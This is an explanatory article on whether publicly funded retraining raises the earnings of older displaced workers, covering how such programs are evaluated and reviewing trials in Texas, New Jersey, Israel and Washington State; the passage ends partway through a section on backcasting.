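# Do publicly funded retraining programs work for older displaced workers?

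## Job loss in mid-career, retraining, and how its effect is measured

Since at least the early 1960s, governments have paid to retrain people who lose steady jobs. The US Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act in 1962, at first to retrain workers who had lost their jobs to new technology. It has replaced that law several times, most recently with the Workforce Investment Act of 1998 (WIA) and its successor, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA). Sweden, Denmark, Germany and Singapore also run retraining programs. All these programs have much the same aim. When a plant closes, for example, its workers learn a different occupation at public expense so that they can return to work at close to their old wage. Whether this works is less clear for someone of 45 or 58, who usually has more pay to lose than a younger worker and fewer working years in which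 a course could pay for itself.

Economists call workers displaced when they have permanently lost a steady job through no fault of their own, because the plant shut or moved, the work ran short, or the employer abolished the position. The term excludes people fired for poor work and those on temporary layoff who expect to go back. Most definitions also require some time with the employer, because people who had only just arrived tend to find similar work at similar pay. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs a Displaced Worker Survey every two years, focuses on people who had spent at least three years in the job they lost.

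Retraining teaches displaced workers the skills of a different job or occupation, in a classroom or at a workplace. Job-search assistance is much cheaper and provides counselling, job listings, résumé help and practice interviews, but doesn't teach a new occupation. Many programs offer both under one name, so training may account for little of a program's good result.

### Who counts as older

"Older" has no agreed meaning. *Older Displaced Workers in the Context of an Aging and Slowly Growing Population* (Congressional Research Service, 2010) attributes this to the surveys researchers use and the wording of statutes. Some researchers start at 40 and others at 55. The Health and Retirement Study, a survey that has followed Americans in later life since 1992, starts above 50, and some analysts stop at 65 to avoid the effects of pensions. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*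 (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) used a cutoff of 35 for laid-off workers who took college courses in Washington State. Goldman Sachs also used 35 in its analysis of AI layoffs in October 2026, which found that workers above that age were hit hardest, as reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

In the Washington data, the men and women aged 35 and over were about 44 on average, and Jacobson and his co-authors assumed they had 22 working years left. A result for that group is mostly about people in their forties. It might also hold for a 60-year-old, but confirming that would take other evidence.

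### What job loss costs

Between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for three years or more. That was 746,000 more than in the previous survey period, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026). By January 2026 about 66% of them were working again. The reemployment rate falls steeply with age, as shown in the table below, which uses data from the Bureau's *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) and, for the previous survey, *Worker Displacement* (2024).

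| Age | Working again, January 2026 | Working again, January 2024 | Neither working nor looking, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 54 | 72.9% | 74.5% | 8.8% |
| 55 to 64 | 57.3% | 55.3% | 28.6% |
| 65 and over | 38.6% | 34.4% | 52.5% |

A change of two or three points between rounds means little, since the Bureau interviews about 60,000 households and only a small number of them include someone who lost a long-held job. The gap between the age groups is more meaningful, and it also appeared in January 2008, when 73% of those aged 25 to 54 had found new work, compared with 51% of those aged 55 and over.

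Some of that gap, but not all of it, is retirement that would have happened anyway. The Congressional Research Service cites an analysis of people who lost a job at 55 in the 1990s. Two years later, 60% of the men and 55% of the women were working, compared with 80% of people the same age who had kept their jobs. After four years, the difference had barely narrowed.

Displaced workers who find new jobs often earn less than before. In January 2026, about 49% of people who had lost a full-time job and found another were earning at least as much as they had in the old one, down from 62% two years earlier. These figures understate the loss because they don't include the pay growth workers would have had in their old jobs.

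*Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) is the best-known attempt to measure the full loss. It used Pennsylvania's quarterly earnings records for a 5% sample of the state's workers from 1974 to 1986. It selected people with at least six years in a job who left between 1980 and 1986, when their firm had shrunk by 30% or more. Their median age was 37 in 1979. Five years after the job loss, their annual losses were still about 25% of their 1979 earnings.

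Jacobson and his co-authors estimated the loss with a method that most research on retraining also uses. Workers who left in the last quarter of 1981 earned an average of $21,868 a year from 1974 to 1979, in 1987 dollars, and $19,759 in 1986, a drop of about $2,100. Over the same years, average earnings among workers who had kept their jobs all along rose from $24,672 to $27,767, or about $3,100. If the displaced workers would have had the same rise, losing the job cost them the sum of the two, $5,203 a year. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that the two groups' earnings would have moved in parallel, and the researchers could point out that the gap between the groups had stayed roughly constant for years before the layoffs began.

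In a companion paper, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan reported that the losses depended only slightly on age and sex. To keep early retirement out of the data, they excluded everyone born before 1930, so nobody in the sample was over 56. They also dropped the roughly 25% of departing workers who never again had earnings in the state's records, some of whom had moved away and some of whom had presumably stopped working. Counting their earnings as zero would have added about 15 percentage points to the loss. The finding is therefore that a 50-year-old who returns to work loses about the same share of pay as a 35-year-old who does. It does not cover people who never return to work, and the Bureau's table suggests that these people are disproportionately old.

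A displaced worker's loss of earnings depends more on time in the lost job than on age. Among Washington State workers who claimed unemployment benefits in 1991, Jacobson and colleagues found that those who had held the lost job for a year and a half to three years earned about 10% less four years later than they had before. The drop was 23% for those with three to six years in the job and about 30% for those with six years or more. Older workers lose more largely because they are more likely to have held the job for many years.

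Displaced workers lose most of the income after they have found a new job. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2011), in *Policies to Reduce High-Tenured Displaced Workers’ Earnings Losses Through Retraining*, suggest as a rule of thumb that 15% of the loss occurs during unemployment and 85% in the years of lower pay that follow. They estimate that a typical long-tenured worker loses about $220,000 by retirement. Unemployment insurance, which lasts a few months, replaces little of this, and a program that only helps people find a job sooner does little to reduce it.

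The loss may last so long because people build up skills that are useful mainly to their own employer or industry. Another possible explanation is that firms fill their better jobs by promotion, so a newcomer of 50 starts again near the bottom. A third is that the old employer paid a premium above the going rate, as unionized plants often did. The cause matters for policy because a course can replace a lost skill but can't make an ordinary employer pay a premium. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, a study of people who lost jobs in Washington State during the Great Recession, gives some reason to doubt the premium explanation. Lost premiums explained only 17% of the fall in earnings, and 70% of the workers moved to employers whose premiums were as high or higher. Their hourly wages still dropped and recovered slowly.

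### Why a placement rate proves nothing

Programs often publish a placement rate, the share of trainees who have a job some months after the course. This rate alone doesn't show whether the training helped. If a program for laid-off workers aged 25 to 54 reports that 73% of them are now working, that matches the rate the Bureau of Labor Statistics found in January 2026 among all displaced workers of that age, whether or not they had retrained. A program for people over 55 could place 60% and be doing rather well, because displaced workers of that age are less likely to find new jobs.

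A rise in pay after retraining doesn't prove that the program worked, because earnings are at a low point just after a job loss and most workers then recover part of the way on their own. Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs at the end of 1981 earned $15,669 in 1982 and $19,759 in 1986. If they had all taken a useless course in 1982, comparing their pay in those two years would have made the course seem to raise it by 26%.

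To measure a retraining program's effect, an evaluator has to estimate how participants would have fared without it. Nobody can observe that, so the evaluator compares them with other people, and methods differ mainly in how they choose this comparison group.

Random assignment is the cleanest way to measure a program's effect. Officials hold a lottery among qualified applicants, offer places to the winners and turn the others away. The draw makes the two groups alike on average in schooling, health, motivation and everything else, including things that no one recorded. Some years later, evaluators compare the average earnings of all the winners with those of all the losers. They must include winners who never turned up, since dropping them would make the groups unlike again. This comparison gives the effect of the offer. To get the effect of the training, evaluators divide by the difference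 in the share of each group that trained. If the winners earn $500 a year more, and 60% of them took a course against 10% of the losers, who found one elsewhere, then training raised earnings by an average of $500 / 0.5, or $1,000 a year, for people who trained because of the offer. This calculation is valid only if the offer did not affect the earnings of people whose training it didn't change.

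A lottery measures the effect of training only on the sort of people who apply. It also can't detect crowding out, where a trained worker gets a job that another jobseeker would otherwise have had, because that jobseeker is often outside the study. Samples are often too small and the follow-up too short. Jacobson and colleagues estimate that, at what programs usually cost, a lasting gain of only $500 a year would be a respectable return, but pay varies so much from person to person that it takes a very large study to detect a gain that small.

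Matching, which needs no lottery, pairs each trainee with one or more displaced workers who didn't train but had the same age, sex, schooling, former industry and earnings history, and then compares their later earnings. It costs little, and with government wage records it can cover tens of thousands of people. Its weakness is that trainees may differ from the other workers in ways that the records don't show. In Washington State, 55% of male trainees aged 35 and over had some education beyond high school, against 43% of men of that age who didn't train, yet the two groups had earned almost the same before the layoffs. The trainees had therefore been earning less than one would expect from their schooling. Perhaps whatever held their earnings down continued to do so after training, in which case matching on schooling makes the courses look less effective than they were. Or people who go back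 to school at 45 may have more drive than similar workers who don't, in which case matching makes the courses look more effective than they were.

The other two designs use the element of chance in how a program runs. One is the age cutoff, which can be used where a program admits people only from a certain age. If a benefit starts at 50, people who lost their jobs at 49 and a half are nearly the same as those who lost them at 50 and a half, except that only the older group can have it. The evaluator plots later earnings against age at job loss and looks for a jump at 50. This works only if nothing else relevant changes at that age and people cannot shift the date they lose their jobs. Even then, the result applies to people of about 50 and may not hold for those of 60.

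The lenient-official design relies on applications being assigned by chance to officials who differ in how readily they approve training. Suppose applications go to officials more or less in turn, and one official approves 80% of them while another approves 50%. The two groups of applicants are alike on average, so any later difference in their earnings comes from the extra 30 percentage points of approvals. If the lenient official's applicants go on to earn $600 a year more, each extra approval raised earnings by an average of $600 / 0.3, or $2,000 a year. This estimate applies to borderline applicants, whom one official would accept and another refuse, and these are often the people a government would reach by expanding a program. The estimate is unreliable if applications aren't assigned at random, or if lenient officials also help their applicants in other ways.

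### The lock-in effect

People in class aren't working, and most aren't looking very hard for work. Their employment and earnings fall behind those of similar people who went straight back to the job market, which economists call the lock-in effect. In Washington State, Jacobson and colleagues found that studying roughly full time was associated with earnings 60% lower for displaced workers under 35 and 75% lower for those 35 and over. They regard these figures as upper limits, since some people surely enrolled because their job search was going badly and would have earned little that term anyway.

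Because of lock-in, an evaluation's results depend on how long it follows participants. A study that stops a year after people enroll will capture nearly all of the earnings lost during training and almost none of the gain, so long courses will look worse than job-search assistance. That ranking may reverse over ten years. But the lost time is a larger share of an older worker's remaining career. Twenty months of study takes up about 5% of a 35-year working future and 11% of a 15-year one.

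### When training pays

Whether a course is worth taking comes down to whether the later gains, discounted for the wait, exceed the cost. Jacobson and colleagues write the condition for one worker as follows, with the letters slightly changed:

d × (1 − (1 + r)^−N) / r − C > 0

Here d is how much the course raises the worker's annual pay, N is the number of working years left, and C is the cost, which includes tuition, books, and forgone earnings (the pay the worker would have earned during the course). The discount rate r accounts for a dollar next year being worth a little less than a dollar today. The fraction in the middle is today's value of $1 a year for N years. At a discount rate of 2%, it is about $25 for 35 years and $12.85 for 15 years.

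Their example uses a course that costs $10,000 and raises earnings by $2,000 a year. For a 30-year-old who expects to work another 35 years, the gains are worth about $50,000 today, or $40,000 after the cost. For a 50-year-old with 15 years left to work, they are worth $25,700, or $15,700 after the cost. The 50-year-old would need the course to add about $3,900 a year, nearly twice as much, to do as well as the younger worker. A 57-year-old who plans to stop working at 65 gains about $4,700 after the cost, and the course loses money for anyone with less than about five and a half years of work left.

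This calculation assumes that the gain from retraining is the same every year until retirement, which is doubtful if the new skill loses its value early. It also assumes that the worker knows N, the number of working years left, but a 50-year-old who has just lost a long-held job may not work the 15 more years they planned.

If older workers need a bigger yearly gain to make a course worthwhile, fewer of them should enroll, and the Washington data fit that prediction. After allowing for education, earnings and former industry, men aged 20 to 24 were 23 percentage points more likely to sign up for a college course after losing a job than men aged 55 to 60. Men aged 35 to 39 were only 6 points more likely to do so than the oldest group. The older workers who do enroll should then be those with unusually good reasons to expect a large gain. A good result for them would therefore not show that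 the government should persuade other 55-year-olds to enroll, a point Jacobson and his co-authors also make.

Economists estimate that a year of ordinary schooling raises pay by roughly 10%. Whether college courses do as much for laid-off adults is a separate question, but if they did, a worker whose pay had fallen from $30,000 to $25,000 would need about two years of them to get back to the old level. Jacobson and his co-authors put the cost of such a program at about $70,000, made up of $30,000 for teaching and $40,000 in forgone earnings. Under their condition, with a 2% discount rate, a 30-year-old comes out about $55,000 ahead, but a 50-year-old ends up nearly $6,000 behind, even though the program restores the worker's old pay.

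Most real programs have spent around a tenth of that amount per person, and the three economists think it reasonable to expect a wage gain of 2% or 3% from a course that costs $3,000 to provide. On a $25,000 wage, that is $500 to $750 a year, worth between $6,400 and $9,600 to a 50-year-old over 15 years. A short, cheap course can therefore easily pay for itself at that age, provided the trainee doesn't give up much work to attend. The worker would still earn over $4,000 a year less than in the old job.

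## Random-assignment trials of job-search help and training

A training course is worth its cost only if it does more for a displaced worker than cheaper help, usually job-search assistance. *Back to Work* (Bloom 1990) reports the results of the Texas Worker Adjustment Demonstration, a trial that compared the two directly. The state began the trial in 1984 and ran it for about a year at one site in Houston and two in El Paso.

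### Job-search help with and without a course in Texas

The evaluators held a lottery among 2,259 unemployed applicants and later obtained records for 2,192 of them, 1,366 men and 826 women. Nearly all qualified for unemployment benefits. Houston's applicants were mostly white-collar workers, many from the petrochemical industry, and the men had earned an average of $13.41 an hour. In El Paso, nearly all the applicants were Hispanic, many came from clothing factories, and average pay in the lost jobs ranged from $4.36 to $5.77 an hour.

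Few participants were old. The median age was 38 for the Houston men, 33 for the El Paso men and 35 for the El Paso women, and no more than 10% of the men or of the women at any site were over 54. Many had also spent little time in the job they lost. Half of the men in Houston's control group had held it for about a year or less, short of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' three-year tenure rule, and they probably had less pay to recover than someone who had lost a job of twenty years.

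Only the Houston site tested training separately from job-search assistance. Staff there offered one group only job-search assistance, which lasted six weeks: a full-time week of written exercises about careers, a week of half-day classes on finding vacancies, writing résumés and handling interviews, and four weeks with access to telephones, typewriters and advisers. Staff offered another group the same six weeks, after which some of its members could train at Houston Community College or on the job. The control group got neither but could still use the state's ordinary job listings and counselling.

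The table shows Bloom's estimates for the Houston men. Too few women enrolled there for a fair comparison. The gains are averaged over all the men who received an offer, whether or not they turned up.

| Offer to Houston men | Took part | Extra earnings, first year | Extra weeks worked, second half of the year | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-search help only | 62% | $403 | 3.0 | $1,460 to $2,072 |
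| Job-search help, then training for some | 65% | $320 | 0.9 | $2,981 to $3,381 |

Adding courses to the offer raised the cost by at least $900 per participant, and the men who could take them did no better. Of the four gains in the table, only the three extra weeks of work were statistically significant, meaning a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. Neither offer paid for itself within the year. The costs are ranges because the site didn't keep separate accounts for training and job-search help, so Bloom had to assume how much more training cost.

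The Houston result is weaker evidence against training than it looks. About 27% of the men offered access to courses trained, or 41% of those who took part in the program. Each trainee would have had to gain about $375 for the group's average earnings to rise by $100, and a trial with a few hundred men in each group could easily miss a gain of that size. The courses also suited few of the men. The college taught air conditioning, computer maintenance and automotive electronics, while 57% of the men had come from white-collar jobs. Classroom trainees stayed enrolled for about 23 weeks on average and the evaluators stopped measuring after a year, so the lock-in effect took up much of the period they measured. Bloom concluded only that this training did not help these men.

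In El Paso, everyone with an offer started with a week of job-search classes. Staff then placed some in training, 57% of participants at one site and 26% at the other, so the measured gains combine the effects of both kinds of help and can't be separated. Women who took part earned $1,148 more in the first year than they otherwise would have, a statistically significant gain of 34%. A year after the lottery, they were still earning about $17 a week more. The program cost $725 per participant at one site and $1,099 at the other. For men in both cities, the gain from taking part was $673, or 8%, and was not statistically significant. Most of it came in the second quarter, when participants seem to have found work a little sooner, and it had disappeared by the end of the year.

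Bloom also split the results at age 35, close to the middle of the sample. The figures below are gains in first-year earnings for people who took part.

| Participants | Under 35 | 35 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Houston men | −$157 | $737 |
| El Paso men | $667 | $716 |
| El Paso women | $1,647 | $510 |

Only the gain for El Paso women under 35 is statistically significant, even though Bloom used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass. However, Houston men aged 35 and over worked 3.5 weeks more in the second half of the year, a statistically significant gain. Older men did at least as well as younger men, but older women did worse than younger women, so the results show no consistent pattern by age. The trial had so few participants over 54 that it provides almost no evidence about them.

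Houston's program seems to have raised earnings by $1,297 for men from white-collar jobs and lowered them by $1,774 for men from blue-collar jobs. Neither estimate is statistically significant, but the pattern is plausible because the provider had designed its career exercises for professionals.

### Other American demonstrations of the 1980s

In *Does Training Work for Displaced Workers?*, Leigh (1990) compared the Texas trial with three other federally funded demonstrations from the same decade. Classroom training did not add enough to job-search assistance in any of them to justify the extra cost.

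The Buffalo program served mostly steel and auto workers, who had spent about ten years in the jobs they lost and had been out of work for more than a year on average. They fit the usual idea of a displaced worker better than the Texans did. Job-search assistance alone cost $851 per participant and raised average weekly earnings by an estimated $134 over the next six months. Combining it with classroom training cost $3,282 per participant and raised weekly earnings by an estimated $122, a gain that was not statistically significant. The combination raised the share of those six months spent in work by 47 percentage points, compared with 33 for job-search assistance alone.

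These estimates are shaky. A lottery decided which workers from six plants received an invitation, but only 16% of those invited came, and counsellors then chose who would train. The evaluators used a statistical model to correct for differences between those who came and those who didn't. They estimated an overall gain in weekly earnings equal to 195% of the average before the program, which is so large that the correction probably missed something. They also found that the services increased time in work more for people under 45 than for older people. But the services also helped workers who had spent over ten years in the lost job more than those with less time in it, and workers with long service are usually older.

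Michigan's Downriver program did not assign workers at random, so its evaluators compared workers from BASF, Dana and Ford plants with workers from other plants in the area. Among former BASF workers, the program raised the share who found a job by about 20 percentage points, while among former Ford workers it appeared to lower that share by 19 to 38 points. The evaluators attributed these conflicting results to differences between the plants that their data did not capture. Classroom training cost more than twice as much as job-search assistance and again made no significant difference to people's chances of finding work.

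In 1986 and 1987, New Jersey enrolled more than 11,000 people on unemployment benefits in a trial. All were at least 25 and had spent three years or more in the job they lost, and 22% were 55 or over. The trial randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of three offers: job-search assistance alone, that assistance plus training or help with moving, or that assistance plus a cash bonus for finding work quickly. The offers cut benefit payments by an average of $108 a person. Participants returned to work sooner, but their advantage in employment and earnings faded over the following quarters. The services were most helpful to people with skills that employers already wanted, such as clerical workers, and less helpful to blue-collar workers from declining factories.

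Leigh concluded that job-search assistance should be the core of any help for displaced workers, and that governments should offer classroom training only to carefully screened people who had good local courses available. The evidence for job-search assistance is stronger than the evidence for classroom training. Colleges had little time to put together courses for demonstrations that lasted about a year, and the follow-ups were short.

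Job-search assistance mainly got people working sooner, which does little about the years of lower pay that make up most of a long-tenured worker's loss.

### Training vouchers under the Workforce Investment Act

The Labor Department returned to the question in 2011 with the WIA Adult and Dislocated Worker Programs Gold Standard Evaluation, led by the research firm Mathematica. It covered 28 local areas, chosen largely at random from across the country. WIA offered services in three steps. Anyone could use the core services, such as job listings and information about local employers. Intensive services added one-to-one counselling, skills assessments and workshops. Training came last, usually as a voucher toward a course from an approved provider. A lottery gave some jobseekers access to all three steps, some to core and intensive services, and some to core services alone.

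*Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017), by Kenneth Fortson and colleagues at Mathematica, reports results for the first 30 months. Access to intensive services raised earnings, though the size of the gain differed considerably between survey answers and government wage records. Adding access to WIA money for training produced no detectable further gain. The ranking is the same as in the 1980s, but this study had a much larger sample and a longer follow-up.

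The courses may still have helped trainees. People without access to WIA vouchers could train with a federal Pell grant, money from another program or their own savings, and many did. The lottery therefore affected how people paid for training more than whether they trained. Suppose 40% of the people with access to vouchers took a course, compared with 30% of those without. If the course raised each trainee's pay by $2,000 a year, average pay would be only $200 a year higher in the group with access, a difference that is easy to miss even in a large trial. The evaluation is good evidence of what jobseekers would lose if WIA stopped paying for courses while other sources of money remained, but it can't show how the trainees would have fared without any training.

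The main results also combine two programs with different clients. WIA's adult program gave priority to people with low incomes, many of whom had never held a job for long, while its dislocated worker program served people who had lost steady jobs. The combined average is therefore a poor guide to how a voucher affects a laid-off 55-year-old machinist. Most clients also chose their own courses, without the close employer involvement typical of sector programs, which have done better in some trials.

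*Does Federally-Funded Job Training Work?* (2013), by Fredrik Andersson, Harry Holzer, Julia Lane and colleagues, reported results for displaced workers separately from those for clients of the Workforce Investment Act (WIA) adult program. The study did not assign training at random. It used administrative records from two states to compare WIA clients who trained with similar clients who received only other WIA services. Adult-program clients who trained had moderately higher employment and earnings afterward and worked for somewhat better employers, but displaced workers who trained had no such gains.

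One likely reason is that displaced workers give up more pay during months of study than people who have rarely worked, because someone with a solid work history can usually find some kind of job fairly soon. But the comparison is also less reliable for displaced workers. Researchers match people largely on past earnings, which are a poor guide to what someone could earn next when their occupation is disappearing.

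### Teaching older professionals to search online

Job-search assistance could recover more of the loss if it helped people find better jobs as well as find them sooner. Israel's employment service tried this between November 2016 and November 2019 with skilled unemployed men aged 45 to 63 and women aged 45 to 59, since women could retire earlier. Kutai, Saporta-Eksten and Schlosser (2026), in *Job Search Assistance for Older Unemployed in the Digital Era*, followed them through government records. The men in the trial were 56 on average and the women 55. Management was the most common occupation among eligible people, and nearly all the people in the trial had worked steadily until they lost their jobs.

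At each of ten employment offices, a computer randomly picked two-thirds of the eligible people. Caseworkers gave them a voucher worth 4,000 shekels (about $1,100) for a privately run program. Participants attended 10 to 12 weekly meetings. They worked out what pay they could realistically expect, learned to look for work on LinkedIn and Facebook, and practiced tailoring a résumé to each vacancy so that it would get past the screening software many employers use. Tailoring a résumé is harder for someone with a thirty-year career. Participants could also use a shared office with other jobseekers and program staff. Unlike many such programs, this one did not check whether people were applying for jobs or press them to take the first one they found.

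About 28% of the people with a voucher used it, and they were more often graduates and higher earners than those who did not. Just under 3% of the control group heard about the program on their own and paid to attend. The table shows monthly earnings in shekels 18 months after the lottery, with standard errors in parentheses, for the 5,356 people whom the researchers could follow that long before the COVID-19 pandemic. The true effect is probably within about two standard errors of the estimate.

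| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings in the control group | 9,581 | 6,938 |
| Effect of the voucher offer | +1,113 (452) | −122 (409) |
| Effect of taking part | +4,349 (1,781) | −482 (1,606) |

Men who took part were earning about 52% more than they otherwise would have. That is a large effect for a dozen meetings, but the estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a gain of anywhere from about 900 to 7,800 shekels a month. The range for women runs from a loss of about 3,600 shekels to a gain of about 2,700, so a moderate benefit for them remains possible. For men and women together, the effect of taking part was 2,355 shekels, with a standard error of 1,324, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The difference between men and women in the effect of the offer is about twice its standard error. It is probably real, but a second trial might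 well find a smaller one.

The men gained by finding better-paid jobs. They were only slightly more likely to be working than men in the control group, and they did not work longer hours. Taking part also raised the share of men who, 18 months after the lottery, were still with the first employer they had found since, from about 25% to 39%. Kutai and colleagues calculate that the men recovered 28% of the earnings they had lost with their old jobs. Since the program taught no occupational skills, displaced workers' losses may also last so long because some experienced people end up in jobs that suit them badly and don't know how to find better ones.

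The researchers could rule out several explanations for why women did not benefit. The women had earned less than the men and had more often worked in office support, but giving more weight to women who resembled the men in occupation, past pay and schooling did not change the result. Women used the vouchers about as often as men. They also adopted the methods, and the program increased their LinkedIn use at least as much as men's. The men had not simply accepted long hours or commutes that women would have refused. However, women visited the shared office about 30% less often than men.

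The clearest difference was in the reservation wage, the lowest pay a jobseeker will accept. Among women in the control group, it fell over time by about 23% relative to the pay they could get. Among women with a voucher it fell by only about 10%, the same as among men. The instructors had encouraged participants not to undervalue themselves, and men outnumbered women in the program by three to two, so the women may have taken on the men's expectations. But nine to eleven months after the lottery, women with a voucher were somewhat less likely to be working than women without one, and they earned no more on average.

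Higher expectations explain the lower employment better than they explain the missing pay gain. When Kutai and colleagues ran their model with women's reservation wages unchanged, most of the drop in employment disappeared, but the program still did not raise the pay that women could command. They attribute the missing pay gain to women getting less out of the same search methods, perhaps because older women face barriers to senior jobs. They reached that explanation by eliminating others and had no data on how employers treated the applications. The reservation-wage figures are also less reliable than the earnings records, because they come from a smaller survey and only from people who were still out of work.

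The program paid for itself within 18 months. Over that time the average participant paid an estimated 9,820 shekels more in income tax, against a cost of 4,000. All the increase came from men. The calculation assumes that participants did not crowd other workers out of jobs. The researchers think such crowding out is unlikely because the program made only about 7,000 offers over the whole period in a large labor market.

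Men aged 55 and over gained about as much as men aged 45 to 54, but past pay mattered far more. The largest gains went to men in the top quarter of previous earnings and to those whose old jobs had relied more on analysis and judgment than on routine, where finding the right match is hardest. Men who had earned less than the median before losing their jobs gained nothing.

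## Community college courses for laid-off workers in Washington State and Ohio

The Texas trial followed people for a year and the national evaluation of the Workforce Investment Act for 30 months, so neither could show how a college course affects a displaced worker's pay over a decade. *Should We Teach Old Dogs New Tricks?* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2003) used government records to study that longer period. It linked the unemployment claims that Washington State workers filed between 1990 and 1994 to their quarterly earnings from 1987 to 2000 and to transcripts from 25 community colleges. All 65,321 people in the sample had held the lost job for at least three years and were 22 to 60 when they lost it. Roughly one in six (10,405) completed at least one college course around that time, and 5,180 of these trainees were 35 or over.

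Older workers were less likely than younger ones to start training. About 11% of the older men trained, compared with 17% of the younger men, and 17% of the older women trained, compared with 24% of the younger women. Few of the older trainees studied for long. The men completed 27 credits on average and the women 24, when an academic year is worth 45 credits and a typical course is worth five. About a third of the older trainees stopped after one course.

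The researchers dropped anyone who went more than two years with neither earnings in the state nor college enrollment, which removed about two-thirds of the workers in the original records. Some of these people had moved away and others had presumably stopped working. Women and older workers were more likely to be dropped. Adding the dropped workers back made the gains from courses smaller, so the results describe trainees who went on working in Washington.

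### What a year of college added

Workers weren't randomly assigned to courses, so the researchers compared each trainee's earnings with what they would have expected from that worker's earlier earnings level and trend, and from the usual pattern after a job loss for people of similar age, tenure and industry. They found that a year's worth of credits raised long-run earnings by about 8% for men and 10% for women aged 35 and over. The published version, *The Impact of Community College Retraining on Older Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005), put the gain at 7% for men and 10% for women.

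The estimate for men depends on how one treats those who enroll but complete very little. Comparing men who completed any course with men who completed none puts the earnings gain from a year of college at about 11%. Counting credits instead lowers it to 8%, and allowing for a separate effect of enrolling lowers it to 7%, with enrollment itself apparently adding $148 a quarter. Jacobson and colleagues doubted that merely enrolling could raise pay by 3% for years afterward, and suspected that the $148 reflected differences between people who enroll and people who don't. They therefore preferred the 7% estimate.

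Younger and older trainees gained about the same amount. Each credit added about $9 a quarter to men's earnings in both age groups. It added about $12 for women under 35 and just under $10 for women 35 and older, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trainees earned less than expected for the first few quarters after leaving college, but their gains then grew and showed no sign of fading after ten years.

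Longer study brought larger gains. Older men who completed about two years' worth of credits earned over $900 (about 17%) more a quarter, which would recover most of a drop in pay from $30,000 to $25,000 a year. Only 12% of the older men who trained completed that many credits.

The subject of the courses mattered more than the trainee's age. The researchers classed health care, technical trades, other technical occupations, and college-level mathematics and science as technical courses, and grouped everything else together, from sales to humanities and basic skills. A year of technical courses raised older men's earnings by about 10% and older women's by about 21%. A year of other courses raised them by 3% to 5%, but those estimates are too imprecise to rule out no gain. Older men took almost half of their credits in nontechnical courses, and older women took almost two-thirds.

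Only 21% of the older male trainees and 11% of the older women completed more than 20 technical credits, and many of the others may not have been prepared for technical courses. The estimate for a full year is largely an extrapolation from people who took much less. For both reasons, the findings don't imply that colleges should send every laid-off 50-year-old to study electronics or nursing.

### Why a similar gain can be a poor investment

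Jacobson and colleagues calculated the internal rate of return to society, which is the interest rate at which the later gains from a course exactly repay its costs, counting spending by both taxpayers and trainees. They assumed that workers aged 35 and over had 22 working years left and younger ones had 36. For older trainees, the return is about 11% if they give up no pay while studying. If they give up as much as the earnings records suggest, it may be under 2% for men and as low as 4% for women.

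That range overstates how much forgone earnings matter, because the 11% also includes the doubtful gain from merely enrolling. The table excludes that gain from every column, so the columns differ only in how they treat forgone earnings.

| Trainees | No forgone earnings | Half the estimated amount | All of the estimated amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 35 | 10.4% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Men 35 and over | 7.8% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
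| Women under 35 | 13.9% | 11.1% | 9.1% |
| Women 35 and over | 9.5% | 6.2% | 4.0% |

For older men, the gains from a year of community college credits barely exceed the costs. The credits raise their pay by about $1,600 a year, or $35,400 over 22 years, but a slow start after college reduces that gain by roughly $7,000. The costs are $8,000 for teaching, about $12,350 in forgone earnings, and $3,250 for the economic damage done by raising taxes to subsidize the college. The net gain is less than $5,000 over 22 years, a return of 1.4%.

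Students pay only about $1,500 of the $8,000 cost, so they get a better return than taxpayers do. With half of the estimated forgone earnings counted and a discount rate of 4%, an older man got back $1.69 for every dollar he spent, while society got back $0.98 for every dollar it spent. A younger man got back $3.07, and society got back $1.61.

Workers older than the average age of 43 or 44 also have fewer years in which to benefit. By the same estimates, a man with ten working years left after the course would gain about $10,000 before tax. That is less than the $11,250 cost of teaching him and raising the taxes, even if he gave up no pay to attend. Enrolling might still be the right choice for him, because he pays so little of the cost.

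The choice of course can reverse these conclusions. A year of technical courses gave older men a social return of about 8%, even when half of their forgone earnings are counted as a cost. The return on the other courses was negative.

### Who enrolls, and what that implies for everyone else

People with fewer working years left need a bigger yearly gain to make a course worthwhile. If gains varied from person to person in the same way at every age, older enrollees should therefore gain more on average than younger ones. Under reasonable conditions, this would be true even if older people learned less efficiently.

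In Washington, however, older trainees gained no more from each credit than younger ones did. Jacobson and colleagues infer that gains are probably distributed differently among older workers. Large gains may be rarer at that age, so many of the people with much to gain may already have trained. A larger subsidy would then mostly attract people who expect to gain less, and Jacobson and colleagues warn that the net gain from training them could be negative.

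This argument assumes that people judge their own prospects fairly well. Some may stay away because they know little about the courses. Washington's aerospace and timber workers trained at higher rates than others, and anecdotal evidence suggests that their unions and former employers had told them what was available. Experiments with information have had mixed results. In 1996, two mass mailings to Americans with recent work experience had no effect on enrollment in training. But Leung and Pei (2023), in *Further Education During Unemployment*, cite a later study in which a letter about financial aid affected enrollment among people claiming unemployment benefits. If many older workers stay away because they know little about the courses, some of them might gain as much as those who enrolled in Washington, but the Washington data can't show how many.

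### A test on earnings before the courses began

Jacobson and colleagues tested their model by backcasting, which checks whether the number of credits workers later complete predicts their earnings before they enroll. A course can't raise someone's pay before it starts, so such a link would mean that the comparison with other workers reflects something besides college. The model failed the test in two opposite ways.

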